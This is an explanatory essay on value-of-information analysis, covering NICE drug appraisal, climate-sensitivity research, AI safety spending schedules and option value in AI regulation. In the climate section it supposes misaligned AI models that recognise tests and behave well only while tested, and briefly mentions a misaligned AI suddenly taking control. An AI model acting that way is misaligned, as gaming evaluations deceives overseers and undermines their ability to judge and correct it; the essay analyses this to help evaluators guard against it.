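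In the example, approving the treatment with no trial has an expected net benefit of £10 million over the 100,000 patients. Approving it and running the two-year trial at the same time raises this to £11.2 million. If approval would make the trial impossible, outright approval is better than withholding the treatment for two years to run the trial. Withholding it has an expected net benefit of only £7.2 million, because 40,000 patients miss out on an expected £100 each.

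The order reverses if the expected benefit is £20 per patient instead of £100. Approving outright is then worth £2 million, while waiting for the trial is worth £4.4 million. The break-even point is about £56 per patient. A delay is easiest to justify when the options look almost equally good and the uncertainty is large.

NICE has both kinds of arrangement. In a research-only decision, the committee says that "more research is needed" before the NHS can fund the treatment. Before deciding this, the committee must consider how valuable the evidence could be, how long the research would take and whether anyone is likely to do it. It must weigh benefits to current patients against benefits to future ones. Medicines can also get "managed access", in which the NHS pays a temporary price from a dedicated fund for up to five years while new data come in. To qualify, a medicine must have a plausible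 chance of proving good value, and the new data must be able to show whether it is.

NICE also requires economic models to report the probability that perfect knowledge would change the decision. In the example this is 40%, but that figure alone doesn't show how much research is worth. A treatment with a mean benefit of £1 and a standard deviation of £4 also has a 40% chance of being the wrong choice, yet its EVPI is only £1.15 per patient. The manual tells committees to consider the consequences of an error as well as its likelihood. Its section on uncertainty doesn't name value-of-information analysis, although the 2008 and 2013 editions recommended it, according to the University of York.

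### How often agencies act on the results

The method is more common in journals than in agencies' decisions. Fenwick and colleagues wrote in 2020 that its use in real decisions "remains limited". They attributed this partly to a belief that the analysis is complex, slow and hard to interpret and that it omits important uncertainties, and partly to a shortage of people trained to do it.

There were institutional reasons too. NICE can recommend research but has no remit to commission it, according to slides in *Value of Information Analysis* from the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), an American research funder. The slides also say that NICE's recommendations had limited impact on which studies were funded. Research funders didn't consider the decisions NICE had to make when they chose studies, and NICE approved treatments without regard to the research still needed.

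The University of York gives a more favourable account. By 2013 its researchers were working with a centre at Britain's National Institute for Health Research to apply the method to every topic the centre considered, and PCORI was using the method's principles to help allocate $3.8 billion. But York wrote this account for a national assessment of the influence of university research, so it had good reason to emphasise success. Most of its evidence is guidelines, invitations and partnerships, and it does not identify a trial that an agency funded or dropped because of an EVSI figure.

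Other evidence supports the less favourable view. Minelli and Baio (2015), in *Value of Information*, found that funders still set priorities mostly by consensus among experts and other interested parties. *Value of information analyses for advanced cell therapies*, a 2026 review, found no study in its field that had calculated EVSI or the expected net benefit of sampling. Analysts had estimated the value of perfect information, but not whether any actual study was worth its cost.

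### Whether AI decisions meet the same conditions

The health agency's decision recurs with every patient, so a value of £115 per patient adds up to £11.5 million. Some AI decisions also recur. A funder that awards fifty grants a year could apply one study of what makes grants succeed to all of them, and a regulator could use a study of one safety test each time a company submits a model. AI that can do most AI research will arrive only once. Information about it could still be very valuable because the stakes are so high, but an official who chooses badly will have no later cases that could offset the loss. Claxton's rule of choosing by expected payoff is therefore easier to defend for an agency that makes many decisions with moderate stakes.

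AI research also has less time to be useful. In the example, a two-year trial comes too late for 40% of patients, but a developer might replace an AI model before a two-year study of it is finished.

Health agencies also agree on how to measure the payoff. NICE concedes that it lacks complete information about what the NHS gives up to fund a new treatment, so its range of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY is partly a convention. Committees can still use it to judge very different treatments by the same standard. No similar convention exists for the long-run effects of AI, and in Growiec and Prettner's model the acceptable risk of extinction depended heavily on the planner's aversion to risk. A private funder can choose a measure and keep to it, but a regulator needs one that other people will accept. That is more realistic for limited harms such as accidental deaths, for which US agencies already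 use a standard value per life.

NICE can require the NHS to pay for a treatment, but it depends on other bodies to fund the research it recommends. A private AI funder has an advantage because it controls both its grants and its research budget. Testing a model wouldn't improve the decisions of a regulator that can't delay the model's release or impose conditions on it, because no test result could change what the regulator does.

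The agency can also buy relevant data, and the number of patients in a trial largely determines how precise the result will be. AI funders can buy tests of existing models and surveys of experts, but it is much harder to tell how well these predict the behaviour of future models. Medicine has a milder version of this problem when a trial takes place in another country. Suppose the agency thinks the difference between the treatment's average net benefit there and at home has a standard deviation of £400. The EVSI of the trial with 250 patients per group then falls from £76 to £54 per patient, and even an unlimited number of participants could raise it only to £70. Similarly, a funder that has already paid for many tests of current models may learn more from studying whether such results hold for the next generation than from more tests.

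## Climate sensitivity as a comparison for alignment difficulty

Value-of-information analysis is harder in climate policy than in medicine because nobody can run a trial with only one planet, and the effects of a decision take decades to appear. Economists have applied the method anyway, often to climate sensitivity, which is the eventual rise in average global temperature if carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubles and stays doubled. Like alignment difficulty, climate sensitivity is an unknown fact about the world that determines how much caution is justified.

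### What the answer is worth

An early estimate of the value of better information about global warming was quite low. In *What is the Value of Scientific Knowledge?*, Nordhaus and Popp (1997) used PRICE, a model that adds probabilities to earlier models of the economics of global warming. They valued better information about the model's uncertain quantities at $1–2 billion for each year sooner it arrives. The damage from warming and the cost of cutting emissions accounted for 75% of that value, and all the other quantities, including the physical ones, accounted for the rest.

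Chris Hope of Cambridge University put a far higher value on reducing uncertainty about a related quantity, the transient climate response. This is the warming after carbon dioxide has risen by 1% a year for 70 years, which doubles it. Cambridge Judge Business School's *The value of climate change research* (2015) reports that Hope used an economic model called PAGE09 to value halving the range of uncertainty, traditionally 1 to 2.8°C. His estimate was $10.3 trillion if the narrower range was known in time to adjust emissions by 2020, and $9.7 trillion if by 2030. The benefit appears only if governments then recalculate the best emissions path and follow it.

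A ten-year delay therefore costs $0.6 trillion in Hope's model, or about $60 billion a year. Before adjusting for inflation, that is at least 30 times Nordhaus and Popp's figure, even though Hope's figure covers only half of the uncertainty about a single quantity.

Another of Hope's estimates helped justify buying a £97 million supercomputer for the Met Office, Britain's weather service. Hope valued better information about a component of climate sensitivity at about $590 billion worldwide, according to Cambridge Network's *Cambridge academic helps to improve climate modelling*. The computer would raise the chance of getting that information sooner, and that higher chance was worth just under £1 billion to the UK.

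*Using the social cost of carbon to value earth observing systems* (Cooke, Golub and colleagues, 2016) calculates the value of CLARREO, a proposed satellite mission. It assumes that the world carries on with business as usual until observations show with 95% confidence that the planet is warming by more than 0.2°C a decade. The world then switches to whichever of three lower emissions paths has the highest expected net benefit. CLARREO would measure temperature more accurately than existing satellites, so observations would reach 95% confidence sooner.

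How much sooner CLARREO would give the signal depends on the error in the measured trend. The error variance of a trend measured over t years is 12V / t³, where V combines natural variability, instrument drift and gaps in the satellite's coverage. Doubling the length of the record cuts the standard error by almost two thirds. But the time needed to reach a given precision is proportional to the cube root of V, so halving V shortens that time by only 21%. CLARREO would give the signal in about 2040 if climate sensitivity is between 3.4 and 4.7°C, while the existing satellites would give it by then only if sensitivity is above 8.5°C.

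The table shows the value of CLARREO in trillions of 2008 dollars, depending on the discount rate and the path that the world switches to.

| Emissions path after the switch | 2.5% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest cuts (best if sensitivity is 3°C) | 9.9 | 5.9 | 1.0 |
| Cuts designed to limit warming to 2.5°C | 15.4 | 8.3 | 0.5 |
| Steep cuts, based on Britain's Stern Report | 14.7 | 6.5 | −1.2 |
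| Best of the three, chosen after the signal | 16.7 | 9.0 | 1.07 |

Raising the discount rate from 2.5% to 5% reduces the value in the bottom row by a factor of 16. In the group's earlier paper, *Value of Information for Climate Observing Systems* (Cooke, Wielicki and colleagues, 2014), changing the launch date, the 0.2°C trigger or the required confidence altered the results by only 20–30%. That paper put the value at $2–30 trillion but left out the cost of cutting emissions. With modest cuts and a 3% discount rate, including that cost halves the satellite's value, from $11.7 trillion to $5.9 trillion.

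At 3%, waiting for the signal before choosing a path adds only $0.7 trillion to the value of committing to the 2.5°C path in advance. Nearly all the benefit comes from switching sooner, so it depends on the assumption that the world does nothing until it is 95% sure. Even a late switch to the 2.5°C path, triggered by the existing satellites, has an expected net benefit of $42.6 trillion. A planner who chose by expected payoff, like the funder in the earlier examples, would therefore probably switch at once, and the new satellite would then be worth much less than $9 trillion.

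The negative entry has a similar explanation. At a 5% discount rate, the steep cuts cost more than the damage they prevent, so a satellite that triggers them earlier makes the outcome worse. Good's theorem assumes that the decision-maker chooses the best action after learning, and a fixed commitment to the steep path violates that assumption.

These differences could change the decision on whether to build a full global climate observing system. Wielicki, a NASA scientist who worked on both satellite studies, estimates that such a system might need an extra $8 billion a year for at least 30 years, or $240 billion in total. At Nordhaus and Popp's rate, getting every answer 30 years sooner would be worth only $30–60 billion. In the satellite studies, a one-year delay in launching CLARREO costs about $250 billion. Anyone making the decision would first need to choose which model of the world's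 response to believe.

### How slowly the range narrowed

In 1979 a panel chaired by Jule Charney put climate sensitivity between 1.5 and 4.5°C. As *Climate Sensitivity Uncertainty* (2015) recounts, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, narrowed this to 2–4.5°C in 2007 but returned to the 1979 range in 2013. In 2020 a team led by Steven Sherwood combined evidence on physical processes, recent warming and ancient climates to reach a range of 2.6–3.9°C. The IPCC adopted a likely range of 2.5–4°C in 2021. Halving the width of the 1979 range took 42 years. Some scientists still argue for higher values, such as 4.8°C, based on the temperature difference between ice ages and warm periods.

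One cause of the slow progress is feedback. Without it, doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.2°C. But warming melts ice, for example, and a darker surface absorbs more sunlight, which causes more warming. If each degree of warming leads to a further f degrees, the total is 1.2 × (1 + f + f² + …), which adds up to

warming = 1.2 / (1 − f).

Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, illustrate this with an average f of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13, which are typical of climate models. The average gives 3.4°C of warming. An f one standard deviation lower (0.52) gives 2.5°C, and one standard deviation higher (0.78) gives 5.5°C. Two standard deviations either way give 2.0°C and 13.3°C. Equal errors in f therefore have very unequal effects on warming, which leaves a long upper tail of unlikely but extreme values.

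Roe and Baker concluded that foreseeable advances in understanding feedbacks would not narrow the range of climate sensitivity much. They observed that the probability of a value between 4.5 and 8°C hardly depends on the uncertainty in the feedback factor f. In *Why climate sensitivity may not be so unpredictable?*, Hannart, Dufresne and Naveau (2009) confirm this observation but reject the conclusion. The probability of landing in a fixed interval is a poor measure of spread, because it can stay the same while the distribution becomes much narrower. Using standard measures of spread, they find that the uncertainty in sensitivity shrinks almost in proportion to the uncertainty in f, or faster.

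Under the formula, halving the standard deviation of f from 0.13 to 0.065 narrows the one-standard-deviation range for climate sensitivity from 2.5–5.5°C to 2.9–4.2°C. The probability of more than 8°C falls from about 6% to 0.1%, which would matter a great deal to a planner who mainly fears an extreme outcome.

Random weather also slows learning, because it hides the effect of greenhouse gases on temperature. Kelly and Kolstad estimated in 1999 that it would take about 90 years of temperature records to learn the heat capacity of the oceans, according to *Learning and Climate Feedbacks* (Kelly and Tan, 2013). For climate sensitivity itself, Kelly and Tan find that a planner would need 50 to 100 years to learn the value to within 5%. But the planner could rule out the upper tail in about 17 years on average, because each year of moderate warming is evidence against extreme values.

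Most of the benefit comes from this early stage. An uncertain planner who never expects to learn emits 38% less at first than one who knows the true sensitivity. If the uncertain planner expects to learn, the gap starts at 19% and almost disappears within about 16 years, even though the exact sensitivity is still unknown. Resolving the remaining uncertainty would therefore be worth almost nothing to the planner.

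Freeman et al. (2025) show that someone may rationally become less willing to act after learning that expected warming is higher, if the new estimate is also precise enough. Suppose damage is proportional to the square of warming. With a mean of 3°C and a standard deviation of 1.5°C, average squared warming is 3² + 1.5² = 11.25. With a mean of 3.2°C and a standard deviation of 0.5°C, it is 10.49. Expected damage is lower despite the higher mean because extreme warming has become less likely.

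### When evidence leads away from the truth

Scientists sometimes grow more confident in a wrong answer as evidence comes in, a pattern called negative learning. In the early 1980s, revised models suggested that emissions of ozone-destroying chemicals at the 1980 rate would eventually remove only 2–4% of the ozone layer. This estimate strengthened the case of the many governments that preferred to wait for more research. The models left out reactions on the surfaces of particles in the upper atmosphere because chemists assumed they were too slow to matter. In 1985, researchers reported the Antarctic ozone hole.

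A planner who follows Bayes' rule perfectly can make the same kind of mistake. Suppose the planner uses DICE, a standard model of the climate and the economy, but doesn't know about a feedback that adds warming once temperatures have risen by 1°C. The planner will attribute the extra warming to high climate sensitivity. If the true sensitivity is 3°C, decades of observations will make the planner more confident in a value that is too high.

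Even with that error, the planner underestimates future warming and cuts emissions too little, because the hidden feedback grows differently from the effect of a higher sensitivity. If nobody discovers the mistake until 2100, the expected loss in simulations is $1.1 trillion in 1995 dollars. A hidden cooling feedback leads to unnecessary cuts instead, but the expected loss is only about $10 billion.

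A planner who assigns zero probability to the true model can expect to gain from evidence and still lose by using it. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which applies to the gain decision-makers should expect under their own probabilities.

Tests of AI alignment could fail in the same way. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is 50% likely to be misaligned, that an aligned model would pass every test, and that a misaligned model would have an independent 20% chance of failing each one. After ten passes, the evaluator's probability that the model is aligned rises to 90%. But if misaligned models can recognise tests and behave well in them, the passes provide no evidence, and the probability should still be 50%. If the model is misaligned, each pass has made the evaluator's estimate less accurate.

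The evaluator could guard against this by allowing for the missing mechanism from the start. If one misaligned model in five can recognise every test, ten passes should raise the probability of alignment to only 78%, and no number of passes could raise it above 83%. Eventually, the evaluator would gain more from learning whether models can recognise tests than from running more tests.

### How far the comparison holds

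The climate results above come from published studies, but those studies are not about AI. The parallels with alignment are inferences from them.

The long upper tail of climate sensitivity doesn't automatically carry over to alignment difficulty. The tail comes from feedback, and the nearest counterpart in AI is takeoff speed, since AI that speeds up AI research is a feedback. If each advance led to a further 0.65 of an advance, the total would be 2.9 times the original. At 0.78 it would be 4.5 times, and at 1 or more it would grow without limit. A forecaster whose uncertainty about this feedback is symmetric should therefore have a skewed forecast of takeoff speed, with a longer tail on the fast side. Alignment may also have a long tail of very hard cases, but that would need separate evidence.

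Climate sensitivity is also a nearly fixed property of the planet. Research can't lower it, and a good measurement made in 2020 will still be useful in 2040. Alignment difficulty depends on how developers train their models, so a new method could make the problem easier or harder and leave earlier measurements out of date.

In the original funder's example, learning whether alignment was hard was worth 1.4 if the funder knew nothing else. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a change in training methods makes the answer irrelevant, leaving alignment equally likely to be easy or hard. A report of "hard" then raises the probability of hard alignment only to 75%. The funder would still switch programmes, but the report's value falls to 0.65. But alignment research can produce better methods as well as measurements, and a value-of-information calculation leaves out that benefit.

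Climate scientists also get new data every year from the system they want to understand, and in the satellite formula the error shrinks towards zero as the record gets longer. More tests of current AI models can't shrink the error towards zero for a future model, just as a larger trial in another country couldn't settle the health agency's question about patients at home. AI researchers do have one advantage, since they can train many models in different ways and compare them.

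The speed of the harm matters too. Kelly and Tan's planner can start with a poor estimate and correct it. If the true sensitivity is 5°C, emissions come within 1% of the right level after 14 years, and the planner then keeps them slightly low for decades to make up for the early excess. If a misaligned AI took control suddenly, there would be no time for correction, so the evidence would have to come before the system was deployed. Climate change may also involve sudden thresholds, though, and Kelly and Tan cite earlier work in which slow learning and an uncertain threshold together justify large early emissions cuts. Some AI failures could also be gradual, and mild ones in weaker models might serve as warnings.

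Caution can affect how quickly people learn. In models where weather obscures the warming trend, cutting emissions makes the trend weaker and harder to measure. By the satellite formula, a trend half as strong takes about 1.6 times as long to measure with the same relative precision. Van Wijnbergen and Willems (2012) argue that for people who doubt that emissions cause warming, cutting emissions would instead help them learn the cause, because a change of direction in emissions shows whether temperature responds. Raising emissions would also help, but would be much harder to undo.

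A pause in training more capable AI could cut off the evidence that would come from testing stronger models. Research on existing models could continue, though, and would have more time to produce results before the next model arrived. A pause would improve the next decision if existing models can provide most of the evidence that developers need. If only stronger models can provide it, the main benefit of a pause would have to be something other than learning how hard alignment is, such as time to build better safeguards.

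## Models of how fast to spend on AI safety

The climate studies estimated the value of better knowledge of a physical quantity. The nearest equivalent for AI timelines is a calculation that Tristan Cook published in December 2022. It estimates how much a funder deciding how quickly to spend a fixed fund on AI safety would gain from knowing whether AGI is likely to come soon. The calculation uses a spending model that Cook had built with Guillaume Corlouer.

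### The spending model

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models one funder who controls all the money set aside for reducing AI risk, about $4 billion. Each year the funder decides how much to spend on research and how much on influence. Research covers technical knowledge and trained people. Influence is some control over how companies develop AGI, gained through personal contacts or policy. Unspent money earns 20% a year at first, falling towards 8.5%.

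If the funder spends r on research and i on influence (in millions of dollars a year), the stocks of research R and influence I change each year by

R′ = r^0.3 − 0.03R

I′ = c × i^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I.

The exponents 0.3 and 0.2 give spending diminishing returns. Doubling a year's research budget yields only 23% more new research, and doubling the influence budget yields 15% more influence. About 3% of research goes out of date each year, while influence halves every 2.8 years. The factor c falls as more groups compete for the attention of AI developers. Cook guessed that influence would eventually cost 50 times as much per unit as in 2015.

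Research and influence combine into a single number, preparedness (S), in which each can partly replace the other. If AGI arrives when preparedness is S, it goes well with probability

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀))).

This curve is S-shaped, so extra preparedness helps most when S is near S₀ and little when S is far above or below it. The constants l and S₀ represent alignment difficulty. If AGI had arrived in 2022, the probability of it going well would have been 25% in the easy case, 10% in the medium case and 4% in the hard case.

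The funder chooses the schedule that maximises

U = ∫ p(t) Q(t) e^(−0.02t) dt,

where p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t. This utility is the overall probability of success, with later successes discounted by 2% a year. The discount allows for other disasters that could make the work useless, and a success in 2100 counts for 21% as much as one in 2022.

With medium difficulty, the best schedule is to spend an average of about 30% of the fund a year until 2030 if the median date for AGI is 2030, about 12% if it is 2040, and 10% if it is 2050. Cook and Corlouer estimated that the AI safety community was then spending at most 3%.

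If alignment is harder, a funder may need to spend faster or slower, depending on timelines. With a 2030 median, the best spending rate rises from about 25% in the easy case to 35% in the hard one. With a 2040 median, it falls from about 18% to 8%, because a funder with more time can save until it can reach the steep part of the curve. A funder that learned alignment is hard would therefore find it difficult to act on that news without some view about timelines.

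### What better timelines are worth

Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, compares short timelines, with a median of 2027, to medium timelines from the forecasting site Metaculus, with a median of 2039. Cook finds the best spending schedule for each and calculates the utility of both schedules under both sets of timelines, assuming medium difficulty.

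| | Timelines are short | Timelines are medium |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule built for short timelines | 0.213 | 0.127 |
| Schedule built for medium timelines | 0.178 | 0.172 |

In Cook's table, replacing the wrong spending schedule with the right one raises utility by 20% if timelines are short and by 35% if they are medium. The summary at the top of the post gives the gains in the opposite order, with 40% for a funder who moves from medium to short timelines and 20% for the reverse. The table is probably correct, since Cook later concludes that funders who are wrongly confident of short timelines have the most to gain.

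Both percentages are for a funder who starts out certain and wrong, so neither is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). If the funder instead thinks the two sets of timelines are equally likely, the expected utility with perfect information is (0.213 + 0.172) / 2 = 0.1925. Without it, the expected utility is 0.170 for the short schedule and 0.175 for the medium one. The EVPI is therefore at most 0.0175, or 10% of the expected utility without the information. This limit is highest, at about 11%, when the probability of short timelines is 56%. It is about 2% for a funder who is 90% sure of short timelines.

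The 10% is an upper limit because the funder could also choose a compromise between the two schedules, like the robust programme in the earlier example. Cook's four numbers allow a rough estimate of how much a compromise helps. On a graph like Ramsey's, with the probability of short timelines along the bottom, the best available utility is a curve that touches the medium schedule's straight line at 0% and the short schedule's at 100%. A cubic curve that fits gives a utility of 0.1825 at even odds, which lowers the EVPI to 0.010, or about 5.5%.

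"Perfect information" here means learning which set of timelines is correct. The funder would still not know the year, since even the short timelines have a quarter of their probability after 2030. Knowing the year might be worth much more than 10%.

Cook also finds little or no gain from changing the probability of short timelines by less than 10 percentage points, and very little from moving between 40% and 60%. The fitted curve gives the same result. Near the best schedule, the loss grows with the square of the error, so following a schedule built for 50% when the right figure is 60% lowers utility by only about 0.2%, while an error of 20 points lowers it by about 0.9%.

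Cook gives the example of someone who starts at 60% for short timelines. After careful thought, this person has a one in four chance of staying at 60%, a one in four chance of falling to 20%, and an even chance of rising to 80%. On the fitted curve, this thinking has an expected value of about 1.3%. The 80%/30% forecaster from the earlier examples would be worth about the same to a funder at even odds.

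The 1.3% gain can be converted into money. In one of Cook and Corlouer's runs, adding 10% to the starting fund, or $400 million, raises utility by 4.7%. At that rate, the thinking is worth roughly $110 million to the funder, and perfect information at even odds is worth nearly $500 million. The conversion is rough because that run starts from a higher utility (0.317) and so must have used different inputs. Still, a timelines study costing a few million dollars would easily pay for itself if one funder controlled the whole $4 billion and followed the results.

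Cook repeats the comparison with a model for teams and individuals, who choose between building up their capacity and using it on work that helps immediately but soon loses its value. Correcting a mistake is worth 18% if timelines are short and 45% if they are medium. But at even odds the EVPI is at most about 6%, less than in the main model. If timelines are medium, the schedule designed for them scores 0.217 and the other scores 0.148, a large enough gap that a team at even odds should mostly follow the medium-timelines schedule anyway.

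In both models, accurate timeline forecasts matter most when alignment is hard, because if it is easy, the funder has a good chance of success on almost any spending schedule.

Most of these gains are available only to someone who can set the whole spending schedule. In 2022, the community's spending rate was at most 3%, well below both the 12% that suits a 2040 median and the 30% that suits a 2030 median. Cook therefore concludes that pushing for faster spending made sense however likely short timelines were. A donor who could only push the rate up or down would have gained nothing from learning which of the two sets of timelines was right.

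### Guesses behind the figures

The model has about 40 inputs. Cook spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more", and gives wide ranges for many, such as 0.1 to 0.6 for the exponent on research spending. Cook and Corlouer warn that their solver does not always find the best schedule, and they think the model's biggest weakness is that it leaves out research paid for by other funders.

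When Cook later let nearly all the inputs vary at random, the best constant spending rate was 4–6% a year. The best plan with one change of rate was to spend about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These preliminary rates are much lower than 30% a year, and Cook expected accurate timelines to be worth less in this version too.

Cook and Corlouer's estimate of the fund was out of date within weeks. They set it at about 15% of the $32 billion they thought effective altruist donors held. More than half of that $32 billion was the reported wealth of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed the month after they published. In their model, halving the fund lowers utility by 31%, about as much as a serious mistake about timelines.

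Much more money may now be available. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) cites an estimate of roughly $370 billion in gross philanthropic assets, more than 90 times Cook and Corlouer's figure, though only part of it would go to AI safety. Many separate donors will control this money, and each has to guess what the others will do. If they all speed up their spending after reading the same forecast, their combined spending could exceed the rate that any of them thinks best.

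Cook's timelines are out of date as well. The short-timelines distribution puts a quarter of its probability before about 2025, so a new calculation would have to start from different distributions. It should also include more than two distributions, because the 10% limit doesn't cover the value of learning that both of Cook's were wrong.

### Changing the plan later

Cook's comparison treats each schedule as fixed. A funder following the medium schedule in 2022 keeps to it even if AI advances faster than expected, and one following the short schedule doesn't slow down if AGI fails to arrive. Real funders can revise their plans every year, so an early mistake should do less harm than the comparison implies.

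Millner and Heyen's *Valuing predictability* (2017) studies how much long-range forecasts are worth to someone who can adjust their plans. In their example, the head of a relief organisation hears on Sunday that a hurricane will probably reach the coast on Friday. She can start moving supplies immediately and redirect them as the forecast improves each day, but every change of plan costs something.

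In their model, a planner chooses a number X in each period. The ideal choice, θ, keeps changing, and the planner loses

½(X − θ)² + ½α(X − X₀)²,

where X₀ is the previous period's choice and α measures how costly it is to adjust. Squaring makes one large change more expensive than several small ones, so the planner has a reason to look ahead. New forecasts for every future period arrive each time.

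The best choice is a weighted average of the old plan and the conditions the planner expects. With α = 1 and a discount factor of 0.95, the formula gives 39% of the weight to the old plan, 39% to present conditions and 14% to the next period. All periods four or more ahead together get about 1%. Even with α = 3, where the planner responds to less than a tenth of the variation in θ, those distant periods get only 4%.

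Millner and Heyen conclude that accurate short-range forecasts are often worth more than accurate long-range ones, even when adjustment is costly. Hurricane track forecasts improved most at long range between 1970 and 2015, but smaller improvements at short range produced most of the added value for planners with α of 1 or less. Improvements beyond 96 hours contributed less than 15% of the added value, even for much less flexible planners.

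A simplified version of the spending problem gives a similar answer. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in exactly five years or exactly ten, spending x in a year produces x^0.3 of research, and there is no interest or decay. A funder who knew the date would spend 20% of the initial fund a year if AGI were five years away and 10% if it were ten. Without knowing the date, the best plan is to spend 14.6% a year for five years and then 5.4%. Learning the date at the start would raise expected research by 5.2%, close to the 5.5% from Cook's figures. Learning it after two years would provide 90% of that gain, and after four years 65%.

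The last figure is probably too optimistic, because it depends on the funder being able to spend 44% of the fund in the final year as productively as in any other. Cook and Corlouer expect money spent late to be much less useful. They consider a "fire alarm" that sounds six months before AGI, after which the funder can spend only 10% of its money, with a research exponent of 0.05 instead of 0.3. The alarm still raises utility by 36%. A one-year alarm, with 20% of the money available, raises it by 56%.

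Those two percentages are unreliable because they depend on the unit of money. Leaving aside the effect of existing research, $400 million a year produces 6.0 units of research before the alarm and 1.3 after it if the model's unit is $1 million. If the unit is $1 billion, the figures are 0.76 and 0.96, which makes late spending look better than early spending. Cook's comparison of timelines assumes no alarm, so this error doesn't affect it.

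Two assumptions also limit how well Millner and Heyen's result applies to AI. Their planner loses as much from being too early as from being equally late, but preparing for AGI five years late would be far worse than preparing five years early. Their planner also cannot affect the environment, so they apply the result to individuals and firms, but not to actors large enough to change what they are trying to predict. A funder with most of the money in a field might be such an actor.

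Some commitments are hard to adjust. The American Economic Association's *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021) gives the example of farmers, who can't change their crops a few months after planting and so need a reliable forecast for the whole season. A funder setting up a doctoral programme similarly needs a forecast that covers the length of the programme. A funder that awards grants each year mostly needs to know whether AGI is likely in the next two or three years, and can wait for more information about the 2030s.

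Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, describes a much simpler method with revision built in, designed for Dickens's own charitable fund. Dickens calculates an equal annual donation for each possible arrival date, then averages these amounts, weighted by probability. If AGI is equally likely in five or ten years, the result is 15% of the original fund a year for five years and then 5% a year, almost exactly the best plan in the stripped-down problem. With a median of seven years, the recommended donation in the first year is about 20% of the original fund. Dickens advises recalculating before every donation, since AGI's absence so far is evidence about when it will arrive.

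### Whether AGI is a deadline for spending

Dickens assumes money stops mattering once AGI arrives, and Cook and Corlouer give no value to leftover money. Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson dispute this in Forethought's podcast *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, which discusses early-stage research. They think investments could plausibly grow 10- to 100-fold. They also think donors should spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion, when AI is rapidly improving itself and donors could hire AI workers instead of struggling to find people. They think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

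Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, reports that MacAskill suggests in a draft that a large donor might give away 5% of its budget before the end of 2029. Carol N, writing for the funding platform Manifund, recommends 30–50%. One reason is that other donors already hold AI shares. In Carol N's example, $1 billion given now might be half of a year's philanthropic funding. If every donor's investments grow tenfold first, the donor's $10 billion would be 1% of a trillion-dollar total. Another reason is that organisations need time to grow, and money given now pays for that growth.

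The comparison of shares is persuasive if the number of good projects stays roughly the same, but weaker if AI workers create many more projects worth funding, as MacAskill expects. MacAskill himself worries that the plan would fail if donors can learn to give well only through slow real-world experience, a concern similar to Carol N's second point.

This dispute could reverse the effect of a timelines forecast on spending. If AGI is a deadline, a forecast of short timelines is a reason to spend faster. But if the best opportunities come during the intelligence explosion, it could be a reason to save, because the wait will be shorter. A large donor should therefore find out what money will be able to buy during the intelligence explosion before paying for a more precise timelines forecast.

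Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, applies the problem to computing power inside an AI company instead of money. In the model, the company at first uses 50% of its computing power to make its AI more capable, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. Going from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts takes 18 months. A regulator can shift computing power to safety research, taking it from either customers or capability research.

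Gan finds that when safety work takes computing power from customers, it should come early in those 18 months, with more of the customer use later, because early knowledge reduces all the later risk. In the baseline case, this lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger starts out smaller. The regulator would use the same test at both levels of danger to decide whether to take computing power from customers or from capability research, so learning which level is correct would not help with that choice. The choice depends on what share of the company's computing power can serve customers once capability research ends. In the baseline, customers are the better source if that share will exceed about 64%.

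Gan also finds that, among the rules tested, committing to constant shares before knowing how well safety research works makes outcomes only slightly worse, unless safety work also makes AI more capable. A regulator with time for only one study before fixing those shares should probably measure how much safety work increases AI capabilities.

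## Models of when to release, pause or regulate AI

The spending models treat AGI's arrival as an event outside the funder's control. Governments and developers partly control when people start using a new AI system, and whether they should wait depends partly on what they would learn in the meantime. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed in 1974 that waiting has extra value when an act cannot be undone and more information is coming. They were considering decisions such as whether to build on wild land.

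### Keeping a choice open

Suppose a regulator must decide whether to approve an AI system that will be useful for two years. It brings benefits worth 10 a year, but there is a 40% chance that it also does damage worth 22 a year. The expected net benefit is 10 − 0.4 × 22 = 1.2 a year. After the first year, the regulator will learn whether the system is harmful.

A regulator that can withdraw the system should approve it now. Approval has an expected value of 1.2 in the first year and 0.6 × 10 = 6 in the second, when the regulator will keep the system only if it is safe. Waiting a year has an expected value of only 6.

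If approval is permanent, approving now is worth 2.4 and waiting is still worth 6. A regulator that ignored the coming news would compare 2.4 with the 1.2 from approving a year late, and would approve at once. The news adds 4.8 to the value of waiting because it lets the regulator avoid a net loss of 12 in 40% of cases, which it can't do once it has approved the system. Economists call this gain quasi-option value, and here it is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) for the second year's decision.

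Waiting is worthwhile only if the regulator is likely enough to learn the answer. In this example, the regulator should approve immediately if the chance of learning it within the year is below 25%, even though approval is permanent.

The same argument counts against bans that are hard to lift. A permanent ban is worth 0 here, less than permanent approval. A temporary hold is still better than approval if the chance of it becoming a permanent ban is below 60%. People who want to delay AI and people who want to delay laws about AI can therefore both appeal to option value, but they disagree about which mistake would be harder to correct.

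### Whether information comes from waiting or from use

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The unknown is whether a "disaster" will come, meaning that the technology turns out to have harmful uses in many sectors. When it comes, some sectors that have already switched will be unable to switch back. A sector should adopt the technology when

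extra output now > μ × λ × η × (lasting loss from being stuck with it),

where μ is the current probability that a disaster will ever come, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back.

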